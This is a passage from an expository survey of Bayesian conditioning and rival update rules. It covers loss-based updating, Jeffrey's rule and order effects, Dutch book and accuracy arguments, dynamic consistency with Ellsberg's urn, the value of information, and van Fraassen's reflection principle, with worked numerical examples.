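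### Losses in place of likelihoods

Some statisticians use a divisible rule other than conditioning on purpose. They may want to estimate the median of some data, for example, without committing themselves to a full account of how probable each possible observation is. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss, or measure of misfit. For a median, this could be the distance between a candidate value and the data point. The update is

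new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × loss),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the data count. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) spells out the requirement behind this formula, which is that updating on two observations in turn must match a single update on the sum of their losses. The formula meets it because exponentials multiply when losses add.

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the exponential factor becomes the likelihood raised to the power η. Setting η to 1 gives conditioning, and setting it to 1/2 or 2 gives the square-root or squaring rule in the table. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* proves that updating with a loss matches conditioning under some probability model only when the loss equals that model's negative log-likelihood, apart from a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data.

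The paper's example is a loss for the spread of a set of errors, equal to the squared error divided by twice the squared spread. It omits the penalty for a large spread that a bell curve's negative log-likelihood includes. Suppose a machine's errors have a spread of either 1 or 2 millimeters, the two spreads start with equal weight, and η is 1. Errors of 1 and then 2 millimeters raise the weight on the larger spread to 0.593 and then 0.867, and updating on both at once also gives 0.867. With the bell-curve likelihood, the first error would lower that weight to 0.42 and the second would raise it to 0.62.

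Under this loss, every nonzero error favors the larger spread. An agent who treated the weights as her credences would know before measuring anything that she would shift toward 2 millimeters, and she would end up almost certain of that spread even if the true one was 1 millimeter.

The paper therefore distinguishes between belief posteriors, which are credences, and decision posteriors, which are weights for choosing among actions. A decision posterior can be a reasonable way to choose, but it lacks some properties of credences. A probability model does not determine η, so the analyst has to justify her choice. At η = 0.1, the same two errors would give the larger spread a weight of only 0.55. Bayes factors between models also lose their meaning. Adding a constant to one model's loss leaves the weights within that model unchanged, but it changes the number that would serve as the model's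 marginal likelihood, and therefore the apparent evidence for the model.

### Requiring both properties

Divisibility and zero expected change together do not single out conditioning, since a rule that never changes the agent's beliefs has both. Cripps excludes this rule with an axiom that evidence can lead the agent to any belief. In the 2018 version of his paper, he proves that any rule that satisfies his four axioms and has zero expected change is conditioning.

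For two hypotheses, the heart of the argument is short. Suppose an agent with credence p in H may see something that has probability r if H is true and is impossible otherwise. If she sees it, she becomes certain of H. (Cripps derives this step from the axioms and zero expected change.) If she doesn't see it, her credence moves to some value q. For the expected change to be zero,

p = p × r × 1 + (1 − p × r) × q,

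so q = p(1 − r)/(1 − pr), which is the Bayesian posterior. The axioms also imply that an update depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods. Not seeing the thing has probability 1 − r under H and 1 under its rival, so she must respond as a Bayesian would to any evidence with a ratio of 1 − r. Since r can be anything between 0 and 1, that covers all evidence against H. Swapping the hypotheses covers the evidence for it.

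The later version requires only that the prior be some weighted average of the possible posteriors, and the weights need not be their probabilities. If there are at least three hypotheses, the rule is continuous, and the agent accepts conclusive evidence, only conditioning meets this requirement. With two hypotheses, the requirement excludes much less. For example, someone at 0.9 who counts evidence twice and will move to either 0.692 or 0.988 still meets it, because 0.9 lies between them.

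Metodiev and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, using their principle of redundant reflection. The principle requires an agent's expected posterior to equal her current credence, both at the outset and after she learns of any event, such as five heads in a row. They prove that once her credence after each event is fixed, only one set of posteriors for the complete data can satisfy the principle.

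The proof supposes that two different sets of posteriors both satisfy the condition. It considers the event made up of all outcomes for which the first set gives a higher credence than the second. The posteriors in each set must average to the agent's credence after that event, so the two averages are equal. But the first set's credence is higher for every outcome in the event, so the averages can be equal only if the event has probability zero. The same reasoning applies to outcomes for which the second set is higher, so the two sets agree with probability one.

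Metodiev and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could still differ on outcomes with a total probability of zero, and that the theorem assumes the agent already uses Bayes' rule when she learns of an event. They deny that this is circular, since the theorem shows that no other posteriors are consistent with Bayesian updating on events. But if the data can take only a finite number of values, the assumption alone fixes every posterior, because each possible data set is an event. The theorem adds something for continuous measurements, where any exact reading has probability zero and P(H and E)/P(E) is undefined. It shows that Bayesian updates on ranges of readings determine the updates on exact ones.

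Without the assumption, the principle does not favor Bayes' rule. The passenger who moves halfway satisfies it if she always updates once from her original credence. If she learns only that the first period was empty, her credence becomes 0.417. If she learns about both periods at once, it becomes 0.350 if the second was also empty and 0.550 if it brought a bus. Given an empty first period, her original probabilities make a second empty period twice as probable as a bus, and the weighted average of 0.350 and 0.550 is 0.417. By the theorem, this rule, too, is the only one that fits its own treatment of events. An argument for conditioning has to come from elsewhere, such as the bets and scores that its defenders appeal to.

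### Evidence that falls short of certainty

All these rules assume that the agent knows exactly which observation she has made. Richard Jeffrey wanted a rule for cases where she does not, such as a glimpse of a jelly bean in dim light. Suppose half the beans in a bag are green, half of the green ones are mint, and no others are. The glimpse raises the agent's credence in "green" from 0.5 to 0.8, without making her certain of anything she could put into words. Jeffrey's rule keeps her credences conditional on each color and reweights them by her new credence in the color. If q is her new credence in E, then

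new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

Her credence in "mint" becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4. If q is 1, the rule reduces to conditioning on E.

Order now matters, because the last input overrides the earlier one. If the first glimpse leaves her credence in "green" at 0.8 and the second moves it to 0.3, she ends at 0.3, with 0.15 for "mint". If the glimpses come in the reverse order, she ends at 0.8, with 0.4 for "mint". *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) warns people who build such models in software about this effect.

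The effect also occurs when the observations bear on different questions. Suppose she looks at the bean, which takes "green" to 0.8, and then smells it, which takes "mint" to 0.7. She ends with 0.9 for "green", but if she smells it first, she ends with 0.8.

In 2000 the philosopher Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule by arguing that such cases do not reverse the order of the same experiences. A glimpse that takes her from 0.5 to 0.3 has a Bayes factor of 3/7 for "green". One that takes her from 0.8 to 0.3 has a factor of 3/28, so it must have looked much less green. The two stories contain the same numbers but different glimpses, so they need not end in the same belief.

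Hartry Field proposed a repair along these lines in 1978. He took the input to be the strength of the experience, which multiplies the agent's odds, instead of the credence she ends up with. Carl Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) developed this into the principle that identical learning means identical Bayes factors, not identical new probabilities. If the glimpses have factors of 4 and 3/7, her odds go from 1 to 12/7 in either order, which is a credence of 0.63. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* proves more generally that an agent who updates by multiplying her credences by weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 ends up with the same credences whatever the order of the weights.

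Jeffrey's attempt at a repair used relevance quotients, which divide the new probability of a proposition by the old one. *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (Wagner, 2021) reports that this attempt contained a subtle error, which Jeffrey later corrected but never discussed in print. Relevance quotients are also harder to transfer between situations than Bayes factors. For example, the first glimpse has a quotient of 1.6 for "green", which would raise a credence of 0.7 above 1.

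An agent can also go wrong with Bayes factors by treating them as fixed. Daniel Garber objected to Field in 1980 that repeated glances in the same dim light would soon make her nearly certain. Five glances with a factor of 4 each would take her from 0.5 to 0.999, although she learned hardly anything new from the later ones. As with any dependent evidence, she should use the factor for each glance given the earlier glances.

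The requirement that order not matter, called commutativity, also bears on how to learn from other people's opinions. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a reader who is 40% confident of something and finds that a newspaper columnist is 80% confident. She has to merge the two figures before she can apply Jeffrey's rule to her other opinions. Averaging them gives 0.6, but then the order in which she reads several columns matters. If a second columnist is 30% confident, she ends at 0.45, or at 0.575 if she reads the second column first. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that commutativity strongly favors multiplying her odds by the columnist's, which gives about 0.73 after the first column. This treats the columnist's opinion as separate evidence, which makes sense only if she and the columnist did not form their views from the same reports.

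### Commutativity or holism

In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg argued that commutativity conflicts with holism, the view that how much an experience supports a belief depends on the agent's other beliefs. If the experience alone fixes the Bayes factor, the order of experiences doesn't matter, but the agent's background beliefs can't affect how much each experience supports a belief. Jeffrey's rule lets background beliefs influence the new credence it takes as input, but then order can matter. Weisberg added that neither Jeffrey's rule nor conditioning can handle an agent who later discovers that her experience was misleading.

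Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that a trick lamp is making every bean look green, and she considers the lamp irrelevant to a bean's actual color. A glimpse of a bean raises her credence in "green" from 0.5 to 0.83. Jeffrey's rule, applied to "green" and "not green", preserves her credences conditional on each color. Her credence in the lamp is therefore still 0.1 given either color, so the lamp remains irrelevant to the color. If she later learns that the lamp was on, her credence in "green" stays at 0.83. It should return to 0.5, because the bean would have looked green under the lamp whatever its color.

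Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that the example applies Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. The rule requires rigidity, meaning that credences conditional on "green" and on "not green" stay fixed, but the glimpse changed her credence in the lamp given each. She should apply the rule to the four combinations of color and lighting instead. Suppose that in ordinary light a green bean looks green with probability 0.9 and any other bean with probability 0.1. After the glimpse, her credence is 0.736 that the bean is green and in ordinary light, 0.082 that it is another color in ordinary light, and 0.091 for each of "green" and "not green" under the lamp. Her credence in "green" is again 0.83, but learning that the lamp was on now lowers it to 0.5.

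The reply works, but it gives the agent more to do. Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify which partition to use, and she has to think of the lamp, or at least of the possibility that something is wrong with the light, before she looks. J. Dmitri Gallow (2014) proposes a rule that lets what she learns vary with the background theory. If the light is ordinary, she may learn from the glimpse that the bean is green, and if the lamp is on, she may learn nothing about the color. The rule reduces to conditioning when the evidence is the same under every theory. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that such cases pose a problem for Jeffrey's rule.

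Gyenis suggests in *Bayes rules all* that Jeffrey's rule describes updating on evidence that is certain but unspecified, rather than on specified evidence that is uncertain. On this reading, the agent definitely had the glimpse that took "green" from 0.5 to 0.8, and that glimpse was four times as probable if the bean was green as if it was not. Adding the experience to her list of possibilities turns the update into ordinary conditioning, and the order effects disappear. But people seldom have credences in advance about how a bean will look to them in dim light, and an agent without such credences cannot condition on the experience. She must instead judge the glimpse's Bayes factor after having it, and conditioning provides no check on that judgment.

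## Why plan to update by conditioning

An agent who has credences about her evidence in advance can condition on it, but nothing so far shows that she ought to. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) sets out four arguments that she should, two about bets and decisions and two about the accuracy of her beliefs. Economists also argue for conditioning from dynamic consistency.

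### Bets that guarantee a loss

The philosopher David Lewis devised the betting argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E, but plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in H if she learns E. A bettor who knows her plan sells her three bets today, each at the price her credences make fair.

| Bet | Payoff | Price |
|---|---|---|
| On "H and E" | $1 if both are true | $0.40 |
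| On "not E" | $0.80 if E is false | $0.40 |
| On E | $0.20 if E is true | $0.10 |

The top two bets together amount to a single bet on H, bought for $0.80 and refunded if E is false. The last one is a side bet.

She has paid $0.90. If E is false, she collects $0.80 and is down $0.10. If E is true, she collects $0.20 from the side bet, and her credence in H becomes 0.6. The bettor then offers her $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if H is true, and she sells it because she now considers that price fair. The sale cancels the bet she already holds, so her total no longer depends on H. She has received $0.80 in total and is again down $0.10.

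Without the side bet, she would lose $0.20 if E were true and break even otherwise. The side bet spreads the loss over both cases. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives the general method, in which the guaranteed loss is P(E) times the gap between the two credences. If she planned to move to too high a credence, say 0.9, the bettor would take the other side of every bet.

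An agent who plans to condition can't be led into a guaranteed loss this way. If she will have a credence of 0.8 in H after learning E, then any bet on H that she would accept at that point has the same payoffs as a bet she would accept today that is refunded if E turns out to be false. Her opponent therefore gains no new opportunities by waiting, and Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that nobody can guarantee a profit from simultaneous bets against credences that obey the axioms of probability.

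Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that a sensible agent would see the loss coming and refuse to bet. Skyrms replies that refusing today doesn't help her. If E turns out to be true, the bettor will still offer her $0.60 for a bet on H, and she will still accept. By her present credences, that bet is worth $0.80 given E, so she expects to lose $0.20 with probability 1/2, an average of $0.10. Accepting today's bets costs her the same amount for certain. If the bettor adds a penny in her favor to every transaction, she will prefer the certain loss, because she collects more pennies. The bettor also has reason to come back if E is true. If he shares her present credences and updates by conditioning, he will be happy to pay $0.60 for a bet he values at $0.80.

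Skyrms notes that the argument applies to an agent who has a rule and a known list of things she might learn, and that it doesn't show she must have a rule. If she waits for the evidence and then makes up her mind, the bettor can't plan bets against her in advance. Skyrms also agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require an agent to sacrifice everything else for coherence.

### Disagreeing with one's future self

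David Christensen argued in 1991 that a guaranteed loss from bets made at different times need not be a sign of irrationality. Suppose Anne has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and Bob has a credence of 0.6. A bettor can buy a $1 bet on rain from Bob for $0.60 and sell it to Anne for $0.80. Anne and Bob together lose $0.20 whatever the weather, but neither is irrational for disagreeing with the other. Christensen saw no reason to treat a disagreement between one person's credences at two times any differently.

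Skyrms and Brad Armendt reply that the argument concerns the agent's credences today and her plan today for changing them, not a disagreement between times. Anne has no plan to adopt Bob's credence, so the argument does not apply to the two of them.

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen points out that if the fault is already there today, the bettor shouldn't have to wait to exploit it. If her plan to move to 0.6 commits her to anything now, it commits her to selling a bet on H today for $0.60, with a refund if E is false. Her credences lead her to buy the same bet for $0.80. The bettor can therefore arrange all the bets at once, so the two-person objection no longer applies, and it no longer matters whether she will find out about E.

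How well the argument works depends on the kind of plan. Christensen imagines that hearing a friend was trying to quit smoking would move him so much that he would feel sure of the friend's success. This expected change in belief gives him no reason to bet on the friend now. He also discusses Maher's example in which a superior being promises someone eternal bliss if he comes to believe, perhaps by taking drugs, that pigs can fly. This person can sensibly commit himself to acquiring the belief and still refuse to bet on it. The argument works best against someone who considers 0.6 the reasonable credence to have in H after learning only E. She accepts two different odds for the same refundable bet. Christensen finds it plausible that this is a defect, though he admits that he has no precise account of the endorsement involved.

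This makes the betting argument more convincing but narrower. It doesn't apply to people who misjudge evidence out of habit and would disown the habit if they noticed it. The same distinction affects van Fraassen's betting argument for the reflection principle, since an agent may expect to hold credences that she doesn't endorse. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* examines whether the counterexamples to that principle discredit every betting argument across time, including Lewis's.

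### Expected accuracy

An agent with no interest in betting may still want her credences to be close to the truth. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove that planning to condition gives her the most accurate credences on average, as judged by her current credences.

Their proof needs a measure of inaccuracy. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Suppose the agent plans to have a credence of x in H after learning E. Among the cases where E is true, she now thinks H is true 80% of the time, so her expected score in those cases is

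0.8 × (1 − x)^2 + 0.2 × x^2.

Given E, her expected inaccuracy is smallest at x = 0.8, where it is 0.16. At x = 0.6 it is 0.20. Since E has probability 1/2, planning to move to 0.6 instead of 0.8 adds 0.02 to her overall expected inaccuracy.

The general proof has the same structure. For each item in the evidence partition, her expected inaccuracy is the average over the possibilities that item leaves open, weighted by her credences conditional on it. Greaves and Wallace assume that the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper, which means that anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects them to be more accurate than any others. Her conditional credences obey the axioms, so they have the lowest expected inaccuracy in each case, and the plan to adopt them has the lowest expected inaccuracy overall.

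This proof relies on strict propriety. If inaccuracy were the plain gap between credence and truth value instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.8 × (1 − x) + 0.2 × x, which is smallest at x = 1. She would then plan to become certain of H on evidence that should leave her at 0.8. Even without new evidence, someone with a credence of 0.8 would minimize her expected inaccuracy by moving to 1, which is a good reason to reject the plain gap as a measure.

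The proof also assumes that the evidence forms a partition, which Schoenfield (2017) and others dispute, and that the agent should minimize expected inaccuracy. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) question the second assumption in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. Some decision theorists think a rational agent may avoid risk in ways that expected values don't capture. An agent who chooses a plan with a worse expected result may be foolish without being inconsistent, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket may be.

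They add that the calculation uses the credences she has before she learns E. If she moves to 0.6, she will then expect 0.6 to be more accurate than 0.8. The conclusion that she should condition once she learns E requires a further principle, such as that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened.

### Accuracy whatever happens

Pettigrew and Briggs avoid expected values by scoring an agent's credences and her plan together. In each possible case, they add the inaccuracy of her current credences to the inaccuracy of the credences her plan would give her. They prove that if she doesn't plan to condition, some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total in every case.

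The agent in the betting example has a credence of 0.4 in "H and E", 0.1 in "E but not H", and 0.5 in "not E". An alternative is to have credences of 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49 in the same possibilities and plan to condition, which would give H a credence of 2/3 on learning E. The totals below use the Brier score, summed over those three possibilities.

| What is true | Her credences and plan | The alternative |
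|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.940 | 0.927 |
| E but not H | 1.940 | 1.933 |
| Not E | 0.420 | 0.405 |

She gains a little whatever turns out to be true, so she doesn't need to weigh the cases against each other. Like the guaranteed loss of $0.10, this looks like a kind of inconsistency.

The alternative changes her present credences as well as her plan, and it gives her a credence of 2/3 after E instead of 0.8. The argument shows that 0.8 and 0.6 are incompatible, but not which to give up. Someone with unreasonable present credences might do better to revise them than to condition on them.

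The proof assumes that the measure is strictly proper and continuous, and that her total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of each credence, now and later. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an error in a companion claim, that nothing beats an agent who obeys the axioms and plans to condition. The claim can fail for evidence to which she gives zero credence. Suppose she is sure that the first of three possibilities is false, but plans to become certain of the second if she learns that the first is true. Under Pettigrew and Briggs's definition, she still counts as planning to condition, because conditional probabilities given an event of probability zero are undefined. A plan to believe the first possibility on learning it would be more accurate in that case and equally accurate in the others.

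Their argument requires the alternatives it recommends to be unbeatable themselves, so Nielsen concludes that it is unsound as stated. He corrects the theorem and shows how to recover the argument. The problem arises only for evidence that the agent thinks has no chance of occurring.

### When the evidence is false

The arguments so far assume that an agent becomes certain of E only if E is true. Michael Rescorla pointed out in 2020 that the standard arguments for conditioning rely on this assumption, which can fail. Someone can see a wet street and become certain that it rained, when a street sweeper went by.

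An agent who becomes certain of something false can avoid losing money to Lewis's bettor. Suppose she becomes certain of E, although both E and H are false. She collects $0.80 from her bet on "not E", and the bettor has already paid her $0.60 for a bet on H, which he loses. She paid $0.90, so she gains $0.50 overall.

Rescorla repaired the argument with a second round of bets that she would accept no matter what she became certain of. In this example, the bettor can offer to buy back all three of the original bets for $0.80. If she is certain of E, she values them at $0.60, nothing and $0.20. If she is certain that E is false, she values them at nothing, $0.80 and nothing. Either way, $0.80 seems fair to her, so she sells. She then has no bets left and has lost $0.10, whether or not E is true.

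*Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew, 2020) derives conditioning from a more general requirement, a form of the reflection principle. Under this requirement, an agent's present credences must be a weighted average of the credences she might have later, with the same weights for every proposition. If they are not, a bettor can guarantee that the agent loses money, and some alternative set of present and later credences is more accurate than hers whatever happens.

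Suppose she will become certain of exactly one of E1, E2, ..., En, which exclude one another. Only the later credences that follow certainty of E1 give E1 any credence, and they give it 1. The weight on them must therefore be P(E1). In the same way, her present credence in "H and E1" must be that weight times her later credence in H, so

P(H and E1) = P(E1) × (credence in H after becoming certain of E1).

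Dividing by P(E1) gives the rule of conditioning, and the derivation does not assume that E1 is true. If the weight is 0.5 and the later credence is 0.6, her credence in "H and E" would have to be 0.3, but it is 0.4.

The requirement that a prior be some weighted average of the possible posteriors ruled out little when it covered only two hypotheses about a bus service. It rules out much more here because it also covers the agent's credences in the evidence. But it determines only what else she should believe if she becomes certain that it rained, not whether a wet street should have made her certain.

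### Dynamic consistency

Economists usually start from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If f and h are acts, write fEh for the act that gives the outcome of f if E is true and the outcome of h if E is false. An agent is dynamically consistent if, for every E that she thinks possible and all acts f, g and h,

she prefers f to g after learning E if and only if she prefers fEh to gEh now.

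The acts fEh and gEh differ only if E is true, so choosing between them now amounts to planning what to do if she learns E.

For an agent who maximizes expected utility both before and after learning E, this requirement forces her to update by conditioning. Let f pay one unit of utility if H is true, let g pay x units for sure, and let h pay nothing. Before she learns E, fEh has expected utility P(H and E) and gEh has expected utility x × P(E), so she prefers fEh to gEh whenever x is below P(H | E). After learning E, she prefers f to g whenever x is below her new credence in H. The two preferences agree for every x only if her new credence equals P(H | E).

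Paolo Ghirardato proved the full theorem in 2002. According to *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026), he showed that, under regularity conditions and for evidence that forms a partition, updating by Bayes' rule is equivalent to dynamic consistency. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* relies on this theorem to distinguish credences from weights that come from a loss.

Some reasonable-sounding rules fail the condition. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies agents who adopt whichever new credences are closest to their old ones among those that fit the evidence. If closeness means ordinary geometric distance, the agent divides the probability of the eliminated possibilities equally among the survivors. An agent might have credences of 0.4 in "H and E", 0.1 in "E but not H" and 0.5 in "not E". On learning E, she would add 0.25 to each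 of the first two, which would leave her at 0.65 in H. Before learning E, she would plan to choose a bet paying 1 if H is true over a sure 0.7 in the event of E, because her current credences make the bet worth 0.8 in that event. After learning E, she would value the bet at only 0.65 and take the 0.7. Under a family of other measures, including a modified form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the closest new credences are the ones that conditioning gives.

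### Ellsberg's urn

The theorem assumes that the agent has a single credence for each proposition and maximizes expected utility. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people violate this assumption. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and somebody will draw one ball. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. But most would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

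No single probability for black fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than black. In the second, yellow wins under either bet, so the choice should again depend only on whether red or black is more probable, but people choose the bet that includes black. They seem to be choosing the bets with known chances, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

A common model of such a person gives her a set of priors, here one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60, and has her judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set. Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to condition every prior in the set. The chance of red then ranges from 30 in 90, if there are 60 black balls, to certainty, if there are none.

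| Bet, paying $100 | Worst case before | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |

At first she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". On learning that the ball is not yellow, she reverses her preference, although beforehand she would have planned not to. If she owns the bet on "red or yellow", a dealer could charge her $10 to exchange it for "black or yellow" and another $10 to exchange it back if the ball is not yellow. Compared with keeping her original bet, she loses $10 if the ball is yellow and $20 if it is not.

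Conditioning the priors differently would not solve this. If yellow wins, she prefers to bet on black when the ball is not yellow, and if yellow loses, she prefers to bet on red. Dynamic consistency requires a single preference between red and black after she learns that the ball is not yellow, and either preference will conflict with one of her plans.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the set of priors must contain every combination of one prior's probabilities for the items on the evidence partition with any prior's probabilities conditional on each item. An agent whose set meets this condition can condition every prior and remain dynamically consistent about that partition. In Ellsberg's case, however, the condition adds priors that contradict the agent's knowledge that a third of the balls are red. Under the original priors, the probability of "not yellow" can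 be as low as 1/3, and so can the probability of red given "not yellow". The enlarged set must include a prior that combines these, which gives red a probability of 1/9. It must also include a prior on which red is certain. The worst case for "black or yellow" is then $0, so she prefers "red or yellow" from the outset and no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. The required set also depends on what she expects to learn, so a different question about the ball would require different priors.

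She could instead keep her original set of priors and stick to her plan. After "not yellow", she would stay with black because she had chosen "black or yellow". Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) describe updating rules of this kind, which condition only some of the priors, selected according to her earlier choice. Her preference between red and black then depends on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though she knows it wasn't. Many economists find that hard to accept, but this approach lets her keep both Ellsberg's choices and her knowledge of the urn.

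### The value of free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who will condition should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Suppose she must choose one of several acts and could first learn which of E1, ..., En is true. Write U(a | Ei) for the expected utility of act a by her credences conditional on Ei. If she decides now, act a is worth

P(E1) × U(a | E1) + ... + P(En) × U(a | En).

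If she learns first, she can choose the best act for each piece of evidence Ei, so in each case she gets at least U(a | Ei) for any act a. The weighted sum is therefore at least as great as the value of a, including when a is the act she would choose now. She gains only if some piece of evidence would change her choice.

Suppose she has even credences that the coin is fair or biased 0.8 toward heads, and somebody offers her $10 for naming the right hypothesis. Guessing now is worth $5. If she sees one toss first, she will say "biased" after heads and "fair" after tails. Her chance of being right is then 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.714, or 0.65, which raises her expected winnings to $6.50, so the toss is worth up to $1.50 to her. If her credence in "biased" had been 0.8, she would have said "biased" after either result, so the toss would have been worth nothing for this decision, even though it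 would have changed her credence.

The inequality also supports conditioning over rival rules. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents Peter Brown's 1976 proof that an agent expects to make the best decisions if she plans to condition. By her current credences conditional on Ei, the best act is worth at least as much as any act another rule would lead her to choose after learning Ei. Suppose the agent's credence in H given E is 0.8, but she plans to adopt 0.6 if she learns E. She can buy a bet that pays $100 on H for $70, with a refund if E is false. If she decides now, she will buy it, for an expected profit of 0.5 × $10, or $5. If she first learns that E is true, she will refuse. She should therefore pay up to $5 to avoid learning whether E is true before she decides, even though the information is free.

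An agent with a set of priors can be in the same position even if she conditions every one of them. In Ellsberg's case, suppose she can choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" either now or after learning whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses now, she takes "black or yellow", which has a worst-case expected payoff of $66.67. If she waits, she will choose "red or yellow" when the ball is not yellow, and both bets win when it is. Waiting therefore has the same payoffs as "red or yellow", with a worst-case expected payoff of $33.33. She would pay up to $33.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow before she chooses.

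Sticking to her plan removes the problem, since she can look at the ball's color and ignore it. Under Epstein and Schneider's enlarged set, looking also does no harm, because she already chooses "red or yellow". Anyone who keeps Ellsberg's preferences, conditions every prior and considers only the remaining possibilities must sometimes prefer not to receive information.

### When the agent doubts her source

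The proofs use the agent's own probabilities for the evidence, which may differ from the ones her source gives her. Noor and Yang model someone who hears a signal, along with a statement of how probable it was under each hypothesis, and trusts that statement only to a degree. If her trust is τ, she uses

τ × (stated probability) + (1 − τ) × (probability under an alternative account)

as her likelihood, then updates by Bayes' rule.

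Suppose an agent's credence in H is 0.5. Her source says that the signal had probability 0.4 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, which would take a fully trusting agent to 0.8. Her trust in the source's account is 0.9, and on her alternative account the signal had probability 0.5 either way. Weighting the two accounts by her trust gives likelihoods of 0.41 and 0.14, so she moves to 0.745. Now suppose the stated probabilities are 0.004 and 0.001. The Bayes factor is still 4, and a fully trusting agent would still go to 0.8, but her likelihoods are 0.0536 and 0.0509, so she moves only to 0.513. Because the signal was so improbable on the source's account, her trust in that account falls from 0.9 to about 0.04. Noor and Yang compare this to an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unlikely to be genuine that the recipient suspects a scam.

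An agent who distrusts her source is conditioning by her own probabilities, but to an observer who takes the source's word, she seems to underreact to evidence inconsistently. Noor and Yang prove that, when there are at least four states, dropping one property of Bayesian updating and keeping the others in their list yields exactly this kind of distrust. The dropped property is that making a signal proportionally rarer under every hypothesis leaves the posterior unchanged. Cripps's rules, such as counting every piece of evidence twice, keep that property, so an experimenter can distinguish them from distrust by varying how rare the signal is.

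One of the properties they keep is itself a consistency requirement. If the agent would prefer f to g whichever of two accounts of the signal were right, she must prefer f to g before she learns which is right. They show that someone who violated this requirement would pay a small fee to trade f for g, then trade back once she learned which account was correct.

Experiments suggest that doubts of this kind are common. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 study by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer changed people's average posteriors, and another by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the stated probabilities. An experimenter who compares people's beliefs with the Bayesian answer for the stated probabilities may therefore mistake distrust of those probabilities for a failure to condition.

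## The reflection principle

An agent who doubts what other people tell her may also doubt what she herself will think later. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that rules out such doubts. His reflection principle concerns an agent's credence in A on the supposition that her credence in A at some later time will be r. It requires this conditional credence to equal r:

P(A | later credence in A is r) = r.

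An agent who satisfies the principle treats her future self as an expert. If she is sure that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Sunday, she is 70% confident now. If she thinks tomorrow's figure is equally likely to be 90% or 40%, she is 65% confident now. The 65% comes from a weaker form of the principle, which requires present credence to equal expected later credence. This weaker form follows from the strict form by averaging over the possible values of r.

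The weaker form of the reflection principle is the martingale property. This property is a theorem about an agent who will condition on one item in an evidence partition. Van Fraassen made it a requirement for every rational agent, however she revises her beliefs.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already proposed the weaker form in 1978, and the statistician Michael Goldstein published it in 1983 as a result about "previsions". A prevision is de Finetti's term for an expected value, understood as the price at which a person would willingly trade an uncertain quantity. Goldstein's result is that a person's prevision for a quantity today should equal her prevision today for the prevision she will have tomorrow. A credence in A is a prevision for a quantity that is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false.

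The weaker form can hold where the strict form fails. For example, the agent with even credences that her coin is fair or biased 0.8 toward heads might move only halfway to the Bayesian posterior after a toss. Her credence in "biased" would then be 0.558 after a head or 0.393 after a tail, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is her present credence of 0.5. But she knows that she will be at 0.558 only if the coin lands heads, and her present credence in "biased" given heads is 0.615, not the 0.558 that the strict form requires.

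The difference disappears if the weaker form covers all propositions, including those about her own later credences, and she will know her later credences when she has them. Let R be the proposition that her later credence in A will be r. If R is true, her later credence in "A and R" will be r, because she will be certain of R. If R is false, it will be 0. The weaker form therefore requires P(A and R) = r × P(R), and dividing by P(R) gives the strict form. The halfway agent violates the weaker form when it is extended in this way. Her credence that the coin is biased and that she will end at 0.558 is 0.4, but her expected later credence in the same proposition is only 0.363.

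### Deriving it from conditioning

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves the strict form for an agent when the things she might learn form a partition. She must also know her present conditional credences, and be certain that she will become certain of only the true member of that partition and that she will condition on it.

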